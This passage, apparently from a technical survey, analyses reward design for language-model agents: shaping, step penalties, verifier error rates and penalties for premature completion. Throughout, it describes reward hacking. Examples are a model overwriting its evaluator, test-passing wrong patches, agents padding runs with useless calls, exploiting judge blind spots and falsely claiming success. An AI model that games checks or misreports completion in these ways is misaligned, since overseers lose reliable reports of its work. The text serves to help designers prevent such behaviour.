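For a phone agent, a designer might have a model estimate progress from the screenshots. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds its potential with a vision-language model and notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. But a learned score will not automatically be zero at the end, so the designer has to set it to zero there, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses.

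#### Why a step penalty falls outside the guarantee

A constant step penalty favors shorter runs when the agent chooses when to finish. At 0.02 per step, the total reward for an 8-step run is 0.24 higher than for a 20-step run that achieves the same result. If every run had the same length, the penalty would subtract the same amount from each and would not affect which one the agent prefers.

Müller and Kudenko show where the penalty fails to meet the theorem's condition. With discounting, a constant reward $b$ on every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $b/(\gamma - 1)$. For a penalty of 0.02 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that potential is 2 in every state. The condition requires the potential to drop to zero at the end, which would make the penalty on the last step 2. An ordinary penalty is only 0.02 there, so the agent can improve its return by reaching the last step sooner.

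Designers who penalize each step usually want shorter runs, so losing the guarantee is not in itself a reason to avoid the penalty. Without the guarantee, though, they need to justify the size of $c$ using both the inequality above and experiments.

#### What the guarantee covers, and what it cannot do

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove a version for language-model agents. They study the harness, the software that manages the model's work. They keep the language model fixed and train a small controller to choose the next operation: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. Their theorem covers undiscounted runs of at most $H$ steps and allows the potential to depend on the step number as well as the state. If $\Phi_H = 0$, any policy's expected shaped return equals its expected task score minus a constant. The proof uses the same cancellation as Grześ's. If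 a run submits before step $H$, the potential must be zero from the submission onward.

They contrast this with a bonus for an operation that seems good in itself. In their counterexample, submitting immediately succeeds and earns 1, while checking leads to failure and earns 0. If checking also earns a bonus greater than 1, the agent gets more reward by failing than by succeeding. The example is extreme because the bonus has to exceed the value of the whole task, but small bonuses add up over a long run. At 0.05 per check, an agent with 25 steps could earn 1.2 from 24 checks and still submit on the last step. Their experiments also cast doubt on treating checking as a goal in its own right. Forcing a check before every submission changed the average score by no more than 2.3 points in any of eight settings, whereas a controller trained only on task scores gained 10 to 18 points in three of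 them.

Because of the guarantee, potential-based shaping cannot give the agent a reason to finish correctly; that has to come from the original reward, as Müller and Kudenko observe. Shaping also has no effect in the group-relative training described earlier. All runs in a group begin from the same state, so shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from each, and the comparison with the group's mean removes it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the underlying difficulty: if only reaching the goal is rewarded and the final potential is zero, every run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. Its method deliberately drops the requirement that the final potential be zero, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

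Shaping of this kind gives a head start to algorithms that estimate the value of individual actions. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves that adding the shaping is equivalent to starting these estimates at the potential instead of at zero. The sign of the potential still affects how rewarding finishing appears at first. A positive score for progress adds a penalty to every finish, while a negative score for the work remaining adds a bonus to every finish, including a bad one. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent sent to fetch coffee immediately receives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which ends the run. Fetching the coffee is still the best policy, but the agent has to learn this despite the misleading early reward.

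#### Removing the separate value of stopping

Shaping can also simplify the stopping decision. In the set-up of Russo and colleagues, the agent ordinarily has to learn two values, one for stopping now and one for continuing. They take the value of stopping, $\lambda r_t$, as the potential. Each measurement then earns

$$-1 + \lambda\,(r_{t+1} - r_t)$$

which is the increase in the value of stopping, less the cost of the step. When the agent stops, it would ordinarily collect $\lambda r_t$, but the potential drops to zero at the same moment and takes back exactly that amount. Stopping is therefore always worth zero, and the agent should continue only while the best available plan has a positive value. Applied to the phone agent with $W = 0.5$, the ten extra steps earn 0.225 and cost 0.20, leaving 0.025, so it continues. This is the first inequality of this section, paid out step by step.

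The simplification creates a new difficulty, because the reward now requires a running estimate of $p$, the probability of success. Russo and colleagues can train a model to estimate $p$ because their simulator has the right answer to every training task. Even so, the training procedure they describe learns both values. For an agent working on a phone or in a code repository, a poor estimate of $p$ would make the reward wrong at every step.

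### Where the arithmetic is only a guide

The agent is not told $p$ and does not have to compute it to learn from rewards, but it can only respond to differences that it can detect. In practice, $p$ is the share of successes among all the situations that look the same to the model, so a moderate penalty works only on claims that the model already has some reason to doubt. In CodeActionBench, 173 of 247 success claims were true. If the agents could not tell the true claims from the false ones, each claim would have a $p$ of 0.70. That is well above the threshold of 0.33 that a penalty of $W = 0.5$ sets when surrender carries no penalty, so the agents would keep making the false claims. $W$ would have to exceed about 2.3 before surrender became the better choice, and it would then suppress the 173 true claims along with the 74 false ones.

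The rewards depend on the verifier's verdict, which may be wrong. The $p$ that affects training is therefore the probability that the verifier accepts the work, and it is high for an agent that can pass the verifier without doing the task.

The agent may also misjudge $q$, because it learns the value of further work only from runs in which it did that work. If all eight attempts at a task stop at step three, comparing them gives no information about step thirteen. Training can then settle on a policy with a lower expected reward than another. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots a simple example, in which a controller with one adjustable number has to keep a pendulum upright and is penalised for tilt and effort. The best setting balances the pendulum. There is also a false optimum, better than nearby settings but not the best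 overall, at which the controller does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Raising the effort penalty brings the two closer in value and makes a search more likely to end at the false one. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a simulated human that learns to lie on the ground. A step penalty could likewise make a language-model agent more likely to settle on doing very little, even when attempting the task has a higher expected reward.

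The HarnessMDP results contain a milder example. The controller's only reward was the task score, with no step penalties or bonuses, so nothing in the reward favoured haste. Across six kinds of task, the number of runs with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. On research questions, however, early submissions rose by 25 percentage points and the success rate fell by 2.6 points. The early-submission figure depends heavily on the definition of "early". Under a slightly looser definition, a fifth of the original agent's runs are early, and under a still looser one, all of them are. Yi and Song also trained the controller on a fixed set of recorded runs, so it could learn only the patterns in those runs.

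Group-relative training can magnify a step penalty that looks negligible. Suppose an agent fails a task eight times, quitting after 5 steps in four attempts and working for 20 steps in the other four, and failure itself carries no penalty. At a penalty of 0.02 per step, the returns are −0.1 and −0.4. Their mean is −0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. At 0.0002 per step, the returns differ by only 0.003, but dividing by the standard deviation again gives advantages of +1 and −1. On a task the agent never solves, a tiny step penalty therefore pushes it toward quitting as hard as a large one does, unless the designer uses a variant that skips the division.

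## Deciding whether a completion was correct

The penalty $W$ for a wrong finish applies to the runs that the verifier rejects. The verifier can accept unfinished or wrong work, at a rate $f$, and reject correct work, at a rate $g$. Both errors change what the agent learns about when to stop.

### What each kind of check can miss

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so when they err, they usually accept an incorrect program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Asking a language model for better tests can replace wrong acceptances with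 wrong rejections. In the same study, 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

An agent that can edit files may also change the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a small model that learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) computes the score from the environment's own record of the verifier's results, which guards against the simpler trick of just claiming success.

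Inspecting the final state means reading the result from the software's own data. For the alarm task, a rule would check the time and repeat days in the clock app's database. This rule would miss the error if the agent had also deleted another alarm, and it might reject five separate weekday alarms that serve the user just as well. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with human labels, the rules rejected 44% of the runs that people had judged successful. A rule can also be based on a false assumption. *GRADUS* (2026) describes an airline task whose reference solution assumed that the customer had already flown part of the trip, although the simulated database showed no such flight. The agent handled the case correctly but didn't match the reference.

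A model that judges screenshots or logs needs no task-specific rules, and it can assess open-ended work such as a drawing. It can miss whatever the screen doesn't show, such as an unsaved file, and it can overlook a small detail in a long run. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second problem with a judge that always received the decisive screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered the share of its acceptances that were correct from 56% to 45%. Some judges are also easy to fool, and Gupta and Joshi report that a judge can approve a response that is just a colon.

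*StateAct* (2026) combines the last two methods. When the agent calls finish, a second model must find the calendar or spreadsheet named in the task and check its saved contents. This model receives only the task instruction and read-only access to the machine, so a confident summary from the agent can't affect the verdict.

### How OS-Themis assigns blame

A single verdict on the whole run doesn't show whether the agent stopped too soon or had already spoiled the task. Two judges for agents that operate screens are meant to distinguish these cases. In the alarm task from earlier, for example, the agent falsely claims success in two runs. It stops without setting the weekday repeat in the first, and it saves the alarm for 7 PM in the second.

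Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, divide the judging among four prompted models:

1. The Selector reads the agent's log and picks out milestones, each with a result that should be visible on the screen. It skips the terminate step, which has no screenshot after it.
2. The Verifier compares the screenshots before and after each milestone and marks it as a success, a failure or uncertain.
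3. The Reviewer looks for problems that the milestones left out, such as a missing tap on Save, and sends them back for checking.
4. The Judge decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the Judge names the earliest step at which failure or doubt begins. If every verified step before the end looks sound, it blames the terminate step.

Under this rule, the first alarm run fails at terminate and the second at the step that saved the wrong time. The Judge attributes a failure to the finish signal by elimination, so its verdict depends on the Selector having picked the right steps. On average, the Selector picks about 7 of a run's 20 steps. If the faulty step is not among them, the Judge may wrongly attribute the failure to the finish signal.

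One example shows why the Reviewer matters. An agent that had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note typed "Hello, world!" and terminated without saving. The Verifier marked all four milestones as passed, and a Judge given only those results accepted the run. The Reviewer flagged the lowercase "w", the missing save and the position of the cursor, and the Judge rejected the run after a further check.

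This diagnosis never reaches the agent, because both alarm runs would earn the same completion reward of 0.

### How SeekJudge assigns blame

SeekJudge first turns the run into a text timeline. One model describes what changed at each step, and another identifies the button or field that each tap hit. A third model, Seek, reads the timeline and can query a fourth model about one screenshot at a time, for up to eight rounds. Seek then scores the run on seven scales, such as how much of the goal the agent completed, and assigns each step to one of nine classes.

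For each part of the goal that failed, Seek first checks whether the agent performed a wrong operation that a later step relied on or that produced a wrong final result. If so, it labels that step a *wrong_action*. If not, but the agent claimed completion while work remained, it labels the claim a *false_claim*. Only an earlier wrong action rules out *false_claim*, so the label still applies if the agent took a detour or ignored a warning.

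The first alarm run therefore ends in a *false_claim*. The second contains a *wrong_action*, and its final claim is not labeled *false_claim* even though it is just as untrue. The *false_claim* class is close to premature completion, and a designer who used it to count all false completions would undercount them.

Unlike OS-Themis, SeekJudge passes its step labels into the reward. For a run of $N$ steps,

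$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

where $S_i^{\text{traj}}$ is a score for the whole run. A wrong action and a false claim each have a step score of −0.15, so either one lowers the reward of a ten-step run by 0.03. The distinction between them makes no difference to this part of the reward, and group-relative training then gives every step of the run the same advantage.

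Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to that step's reward, so that the extra penalty would fall on the false claim itself. Across six combinations of model and software, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain. Unreliable labels may partly explain this. On a benchmark of deliberately hard cases, SeekJudge found 33% of the steps that people had marked as errors, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were errors. These figures combine three classes of harmful step, so its accuracy on false claims alone is unknown.

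### Accuracy and effect on training

Verdicts on whole runs are much more accurate. Li, Wu and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 1,409 runs from phones, desktops and the web, 700 of which had succeeded under the rules of the benchmarks they came from. They compared OS-Themis with two earlier judges. DigiRL examines one screen after another until one seems to satisfy the goal, and ZeroGUI looks at the last two screenshots. Wan and colleagues tested SeekJudge on the same benchmark. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

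| Judge | Underlying model | Correct runs rejected ($g$) | Failed runs accepted ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Qwen3-VL-30B | 19% | 56% |
| DigiRL | Qwen3-VL-235B | 31% | 34% |
| ZeroGUI | Qwen3-VL-235B | 29% | 12% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 31% | 11% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-235B | 18% | 6% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 15% | 14% |

DigiRL's method probably explains its high acceptance rate, since a mistake on any one screen is enough to pass the run. Some of the apparent errors are actually errors in the rules. Another model judge disagreed with the rules on 71 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge on 48 of them.

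Agents trained with the better judges improved more. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, training with OS-Themis raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 47.6% to 54.7%, compared with 51.7% for ZeroGUI. In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, agents trained with SeekJudge averaged 29.8% on test tasks, compared with 24.1% for OS-Themis and 26.5% for the benchmark's own rules, even though those rules also scored the test. These experiments were small, with 12 to 24 training tasks per domain, but the gap between SeekJudge and the rules is almost three times its standard error. Both papers report only success rates, so it is unknown whether the agents also made fewer false claims.

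Wan and colleagues also recorded how each judge's verdicts diverged from the rules during training. With CUAJudge, another model judge, the acceptance rate rose by 30.1 points, while the success rate under the rules rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. A false-acceptance rate measured before training can therefore be much lower than the rate at the end of training.

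### How verifier errors change the stopping decision

If the agent claims success on work that it knows is unfinished, the verifier accepts the claim with probability $f$. By the claim-or-surrender threshold of the previous section, with surrender worth zero, the claim pays on average when

$$f > \frac{W}{R+W}$$

With $R = 1$ and $W = 0.5$, the limit is one third. OS-Themis with the larger model is well below it. DigiRL with the same model is just above it, so an agent trained against that judge would earn slightly more reward by claiming success on failed work than by surrendering.

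A judge's average false-acceptance rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of unfinished work. A judge that accepts 6% of failures overall might accept nearly every run that leaves a note unsaved, and an agent can learn to leave notes unsaved. Suppose eight runs all end in false claims and the judge accepts one. With these rewards, the accepted run gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the acceptance was random, the effects cancel out over many groups, but if the judge accepted the run because of something the agent did, training reinforces that behavior.

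Gupta and Joshi find this pattern across their survey. A model trained on mathematics with rewards reversed for 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% when trained without reward errors. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. They found no training studies of this kind for agent tasks, but the drift under CUAJudge suggests that agents face the same danger. A designer should therefore measure $f$ separately for each common way of stopping too early, and remeasure it on the agent's own runs during training.

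Even random errors matter once steps have a cost. If the work is correct with probability $p$, the verifier accepts it with probability $f + p(1-f-g)$. The condition for continuing from the previous section becomes

$$(q-p)(1-f-g)(R+W) > kc$$

Verifier errors shrink the rewards for finishing but not the step penalties. In the earlier example, ten more steps gained 0.225 in reward and incurred 0.20 in step penalties. With the error rates of the best OS-Themis judge, $1-f-g$ is about 0.76 and the gain shrinks to 0.17, so the agent does better to stop early. The penalty $W$ would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.76 to make the extra steps worthwhile again.

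### When the verifier rejects correct work

Rejecting a correct finish punishes the agent for stopping at the right moment. Claiming success on finished work earns an average reward of $(1-g)R - gW$. If $g$ is 0.44, as for the web rules above, this average is 0.34 instead of 1. If $g$ is above two thirds, the agent would do better to surrender a finished task. In the airline task from GRADUS, the rule would reject every correct run, so surrendering would be the best way to end.

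Suppose all eight attempts at the alarm task are correct and the verifier rejects two. The rejected runs each get an advantage of −1.73, so training discourages their well-timed terminate calls. The damage is worst when rejection depends on something the agent can change by continuing. If a judge accepts an alarm only after seeing it in the alarm list, the agent will learn to open the list before finishing, which adds one step and does little harm. But if the judge favours long runs in general, the agent will learn to keep working on a finished task, and Incident-Arena showed how the extra work can undo a good repair.

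### Refusing the finish signal

The software can reject a wrong claim of completion and send the agent back to work instead of ending the run with a penalty. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of puzzle games with an hour for each objective, gives this second chance to four models specialised in operating screens. When one of them claims completion and the software can't confirm it, the software prompts the model to continue. A second claim ends the run.

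One of these models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, still ended 14 of its 16 runs early. This is weak evidence about refusals in general, because none of the four models completed a single objective, and a second chance does little for an agent that can't solve the puzzle. There was also no comparison without the prompt.

Refusals differ in how much information they give the agent. StateAct tells the agent what is missing and sends it back up to three times. *AgentProofBench* (2026) tells it only that the work was not accepted and allows at most two continuations. Its design includes a comparison in which every agent gets two neutral prompts to continue, whatever the state of its work. This separates the effect of being told that the work is incomplete from the effect of having more time.

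The designer also has to decide what happens after a check rejects the agent's last attempt. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares two options for customer-service agents whose proposed changes, such as cancelling a reservation, fail a check and then fail twice more after correction. The software either lets the change through anyway or blocks it and ends the run. Letting it through during training would reward an agent for persisting in a wrong claim, unless the final score still counted the claim as wrong.

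If refused claims carry no extra penalty, the agent has a reason to rely on the verifier instead of checking for itself. In the previous section's example, where the alarm had a 30% chance of being right, checking it first and then claiming or surrendering was worth 0.26. Suppose the verifier is accurate and a refused claim incurs only the ordinary step penalty of 0.02. Claiming at once, and surrendering if refused, is then worth $0.30 - 0.70 \times 0.02 = 0.286$, so the agent does better to let the verifier check the alarm. A total penalty of more than about 0.06 for each refused claim would make it better for the agent to check first.

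Repeated claims also give a verifier more chances to err. If one refusal is allowed, a judge that wrongly accepts 11% of failures would accept at least one of two false claims 21% of the time. If three refusals are allowed, the figure is 37%, above the limit of one third. These figures assume independent errors. A judge will often repeat its verdict when it sees the same evidence again, but an agent can change how the evidence looks.

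Whether reliance on refusals is a problem depends on whether the same check will run after training. If it will, the agent and the check can be treated as one system. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) goes further and has software, rather than the model, decide when a session ends. In a replay of 336 sessions, stopping on the model's completion marker ended 114 correctly, while the software ended 164 correctly and eliminated premature stops. Most of the gain came from sessions in which the model had omitted the marker, since only 8 had stopped too soon.

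On a user's phone there may be no check, and the agent's first claim that it has finished ends the task. An agent that learned to claim completion at a 30% chance of success would be wrong 70% of the time in such cases. For that setting, refusals seem best suited to early training, where they let the agent experience the work that follows a premature finish. The designer can then penalize refused claims and gradually stop letting the agent continue after a refusal. To test this directly, a designer could train one agent with refusals and one without, then count the false completions of both with refusals switched off.

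## Penalising premature completion

The designer has to decide how much to penalise the agent when the verifier rejects a finish. The penalty can be the same for every wrong finish or depend on how long the agent worked, how much of its budget it left unused, or how much of the task remained. The choice matters most in runs that would fail anyway, because it determines what the agent gains by using its remaining steps.

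Suppose the phone agent saves the alarm but never finds the weekday repeat setting, so one of four requirements stays unmet. The table shows illustrative rewards for claiming success at different steps of a 25-step limit.

| Penalty | Rule | Step 3 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Falling with time | 0.5 × (1 − steps/25) | −0.44 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
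| Minimum number of actions | 0.1 for fewer than 5 actions | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tied to a budget | 0.5 × the share of a 15-step budget left unused or overspent | −0.40 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Scaled by remaining work | 0.25 + 0.75 × the share of requirements unmet | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

Wherever the reward rises with the number of steps, the agent can reduce its loss by padding, which means taking extra steps that do nothing for the user.

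### A flat penalty

A flat penalty gives the agent no reason to pad its work. Under the claim-or-surrender threshold described earlier, an agent that earns 10 for a correct finish, loses 10 for a wrong one and gets nothing for giving up should claim success only when its chance of being correct is above 50%.

In group-relative training, however, a flat penalty on every failed run may have no effect. In the earlier example, where three of eight runs succeeded, rewards of 1 and 0 gave advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. Rewards of +10 and −10 give the same advantages, because the calculation divides out differences in scale. Variants that skip this division give a signal 20 times as large, in the same direction.

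The penalty changes what the agent learns only if it separates false claims of success from another kind of failure, or if the runs also differ in their step penalties. Suppose three runs succeed, three falsely claim success and two openly give up. If only the false claims lose 0.5, their advantage falls to −1.04, while the advantage of the two runs that give up rises to −0.28. The designer should therefore penalise false claims of success rather than all failures.

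### A penalty that falls with time

Shi and colleagues charge their phone agent more for failing early. A failed run of $t$ steps, with a limit of $T$, has the reward

$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

The paper doesn't give the value of $\beta$. It also gives two step limits, 25 in its description of the experiments and 15 in its list of settings, and the penalty depends on the limit. A failure at step 9 loses $0.64\beta$ with a limit of 25 and $0.4\beta$ with a limit of 15.

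The rule is meant to stop the agent from giving up before it has explored the task, but it rewards delay as well as effort. Suppose the chance of success is $p$ after $t$ steps, and $k$ more steps would raise it to $q$. Leaving aside the extra reward for shorter successes, continuing improves the expected reward by

$$(q-p)\left[R + \beta\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\right] + (1-q)\,\frac{\beta k}{T}$$

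The first term is the value of better work. The second is a reward for failing later, and it stays positive even when the extra steps achieve nothing. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $T = 25$, a run with no chance of success gains 0.02 for each extra step. The penalty also shrinks as the agent runs out of time. A false claim at step 24 loses only 0.02, so if the alternative is worth nothing, the agent does better to claim success whenever its chance of being right is above 2%.

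An ordinary step penalty can cancel the incentive to delay. If each step is penalised by $\beta/T$, the step penalties and the falling penalty on a failed run add up to $\beta$ whatever its length. With the figures above, this requires a step penalty of 0.02. A smaller one leaves some incentive to pad the run.

Group-relative training can magnify even a small reward for delay. In the earlier group of eight failures, four after 5 steps and four after 20, a tiny step penalty favoured quitting. Here the advantages are reversed, with −1 for the short runs and +1 for the long ones, however small $\beta$ is. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding batches in which every run fails. They say such batches contain no training signal, but under their formula, failures of different lengths would have different rewards. The filter therefore also removes the groups in which the agent could learn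 only to pad its runs.

Some pressure against stopping early remains in groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose four runs succeed with a reward of 1, two fail at step 5 and two fail at step 20. With $\beta = 0.5$, the short failures get −1.22 and the long ones −0.75. Training discourages both kinds of failure, but the successes have the strongest influence.

### A minimum number of actions

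A simpler rule penalises any run that ends before a set number of actions. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models trained with such a rule. After each run, software applies the following checks in order, and the first failure sets the reward.

| Order | What the software checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the run contain a malformed tool call or break the chat format? | −0.1 if so, applied only to the last turn |
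| 2 | Did the agent leave before making the minimum number of tool calls? | −0.1 if so |
| 3 | Did the run reach its time or step limit? | 0 if so |
| 4 | Does the work pass the task's own verifier? | 1 if so, otherwise 0 |

Any step whose tool call causes an error also receives a penalty of 0.05. The penalty applies only to the text of that step, so it doesn't discourage the rest of the run.

Poolside tuned the minimum number of tool calls to suppress runs that "give up" before verifying the solution, but doesn't publish the number. If it were five, an agent that submitted wrong work after four calls would get −0.1, and one that submitted the same work after five would get 0. The easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to add a valid but useless call, such as listing a directory, since the tool-error penalty only discourages broken calls. Poolside doesn't report that its agents did this.

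Because the rule checks the number of calls before the verifier runs, an agent that solves the task correctly in four calls would also get −0.1 instead of 1. The minimum must therefore be below the length of the shortest legitimate solution. A repair that usually takes 40 calls may occasionally take three, and a minimum of three does little to stop an agent that quits after ten. Past the minimum, a false claim earns the same reward as a time-out, so the rule deters only very early exits. In BABA-Bench, exits before any work on the case made up only 3% of early finishes.

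The small size of the penalty matters in Poolside's training because each run's reward is compared with a length-weighted average of the others, and the difference isn't divided by the standard deviation. If eight runs of equal length all fail and one stops too early, that run gets an advantage of −0.1 and the others get about +0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation would change these to −2.65 and +0.38, however small the penalty was.

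### A penalty tied to a budget

Penalising an agent for exceeding its token budget discourages overuse but also encourages it to abandon hard problems early. Xia, Xie and colleagues address both problems in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026). They train a small language model, the controller, to guide a larger one through mathematics problems. At each step, the controller sees the reasoning so far and the percentage of the token budget left. It then picks one of seven strategies, such as exploring an alternative or checking a result, and writes the opening words of the next step. Choosing "conclude" ends the reasoning, so it serves as the finish signal.

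If $b$ is the fraction of the budget left, which becomes negative when the controller overspends, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \min(b, 0) & \text{for a correct answer} \\ -\alpha\,|b| & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and do not penalise deviations of up to 10% of the budget. The formula gives −0.35 for a wrong answer with 70% of the budget left and −0.10 for one that overspends by 20%. A correct answer gets 1 however early it comes, and 0.90 if it overspends by 20%.

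Up to the budget, a wrong answer gets the same reward as under Shi and colleagues' rule, with tokens counted instead of steps. Past the budget, the penalty grows again. For a run that is bound to fail, padding therefore still reduces the penalty, but only until the run nears its budget. The designer can limit this waste by setting a realistic budget for each task, whereas a hard step limit usually has to be generous enough for the longest task.

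The agent also needs to know how much budget is left. When Xia and colleagues replaced the displayed percentage with random numbers, accuracy levelled off at 34.7% and token use at about 5,000, whatever the budget. When they removed the display, the figures were 53.9% and about 11,000. A designer who adopts this penalty should show the remaining budget in the prompt, especially since the AutoLab agents rarely checked the clock.

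### A penalty scaled by the remaining work

In navigation, the simulator knows how far the agent is from its goal, so the penalty can depend on that distance. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WNM-3D*, train a model that follows spoken-style directions by generating future camera views and movements together. A premature stop loses

$$0.25 + 0.75\,q(d)$$

where $q(d)$ is a scaled measure of the walking distance to the goal. A stop with $q = 0.2$ loses 0.40, and one with $q = 0.8$ loses 0.85. More steps reduce the loss only if they bring the agent closer, so a hopeless run gains nothing by waiting. The fixed part keeps a near miss from being free.

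For the phone agent, the share of unmet requirements could replace distance, as in the last row of the opening table. That requires a reliable check for each requirement, and the agent may learn to complete the easy ones and stop. The scaling also weakens the penalty when almost everything is done, which is when a false claim is most tempting. A false claim then loses the agent little more than 0.25, so with a completion reward of 1, it does better to claim success than to surrender whenever the chance that the task is complete is above about 20%. A designer who cares most about the last missing item should raise the fixed part of the penalty.

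In WNM-3D, the way stops are detected and a limit on the reward can both alter the effect of such a penalty. The model has no separate stop action. During this training, software infers a stop when a block of eight movements covers less than 0.15 metres, or when a single movement is almost zero. Turning on the spot for a whole block would therefore count as stopping, and the penalty would discourage a useful action. The software also limits the navigation reward for each block to between −1 and 1. If a block includes a collision, which loses 0.60, and a premature stop that loses 0.85, the limit reduces the combined loss from 1.45 to 1. If other penalties have already reached the limit, stopping early loses nothing further.

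*Embodied-Navigator* scores stops in distance bands instead of on a continuous scale. A stop within 1.5 metres of the goal scores +1, one between 1.5 and 2.5 metres scores +0.5, one between 2.5 and 3 metres scores 0, and one beyond 3 metres scores −1. The total reward for the step is 0.8 times this score plus other rewards, such as one for getting closer to the goal.

At each step, the agent proposes four actions, and the software scores the chosen one against the other three. A premature stop is therefore compared directly with moving on from the same place, whereas ordinary group-relative training compares whole runs. If one proposal is to stop and the other three score equally for moving half a metre closer, the stop gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the agent is 2.7 or 10 metres from the goal, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Scaling the penalty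 by distance, as the bands do, affects the advantage only when the other three scores differ from one another.

Embodied-Navigator also makes the agent less likely to carry out premature stops early in training. Software picks one of the four proposals at random, with a preference for higher step rewards that fades as training continues. In the example above, with the goal 10 metres away, it would initially choose the stop about 5% of the time instead of 25%. The agent therefore gets more experience of continuing past the point where it would have stopped, which a penalty alone can't guarantee.

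### What the experiments isolate

Shi and colleagues found that their full reward did considerably better on AndroidWorld than a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Model | Before training | Trained with 1 or 0 | Trained with the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 31.5% | 35.5% | 44.8% |

The comparison changes two things, since the full reward both penalises early failures and gives a higher reward for short successes. Shi and colleagues credit the higher reward for short successes, but they don't report how many runs ended early under either reward. In one of their examples, the untrained agent creates a calendar event without the requested description or end time, and the trained agent includes both. An early-exit penalty targets this kind of error, but a single example can't show which part of the reward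 corrected it.

Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty for unused budget by training a second controller without it. They tested both controllers on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The table also includes the controller before reinforcement learning, when it had only been trained to imitate annotated solutions. Each entry gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

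| Budget in tokens | Before reinforcement learning | Without the unused-budget penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 31.3% (3,033) | 29.3% (3,366) |
| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 38.0% (4,549) | 42.7% (5,451) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 42.7% (5,463) | 51.3% (6,711) |
| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 46.7% (5,550) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 42.0% (5,814) | 58.0% (10,012) |

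Without the penalty, the controller stopped after roughly 5,500 tokens even when it had more than twice as many available, and at the larger budgets it was much less accurate than the controller trained with the penalty. At the smallest budget it left few tokens unused, and the two-point difference in accuracy amounts to three answers out of 150.

The first column shows that, before reinforcement learning, the controller already used larger budgets and was about as accurate as the final version. Training without the penalty for unused budget made it worse, apparently because it had learned to avoid overspending by stopping early. Adding the penalty mostly prevented the decline. This is good evidence that an early-exit penalty can offset another reward term that favours stopping, but much weaker evidence that it improves an agent whose reward has no such term. The experiment is also limited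 to a controller for mathematical reasoning, which has no tools to call and no external task to leave unfinished.

The navigation results are harder to interpret because both papers tested their stop penalties together with other rewards. Their figures still allow a comparison between runs that came close enough to the goal at some point and runs that stopped there.

| Agent and training | Reached the goal | Stopped there | Share of arrivals that ended correctly |
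|---|---|---|---|
| WNM-3D in familiar scenes, before reward training | 92.9% | 80.7% | 87% |
| WNM-3D in familiar scenes, after | 94.2% | 88.7% | 94% |
| WNM-3D in new scenes, before reward training | 62.8% | 49.7% | 79% |
| WNM-3D in new scenes, after | 62.2% | 53.5% | 86% |
| Embodied-Navigator, whole-run rewards only | 67.0% | 59.3% | 89% |
| Embodied-Navigator, with step rewards and guided choice | 74.5% | 66.2% | 89% |

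For WNM-3D, nearly all the improvement came from the agent stopping once it had arrived. An agent that stops too early never arrives, so the arrival rate in the first column should have risen if premature stops had become much rarer, but it barely changed. The average path also became shorter, from 13.9 to 10.6 in familiar scenes, so the penalty didn't make the agent wander to avoid stopping. Huang and colleagues also used a separate stopping reward, which may explain the better stopping after arrival.

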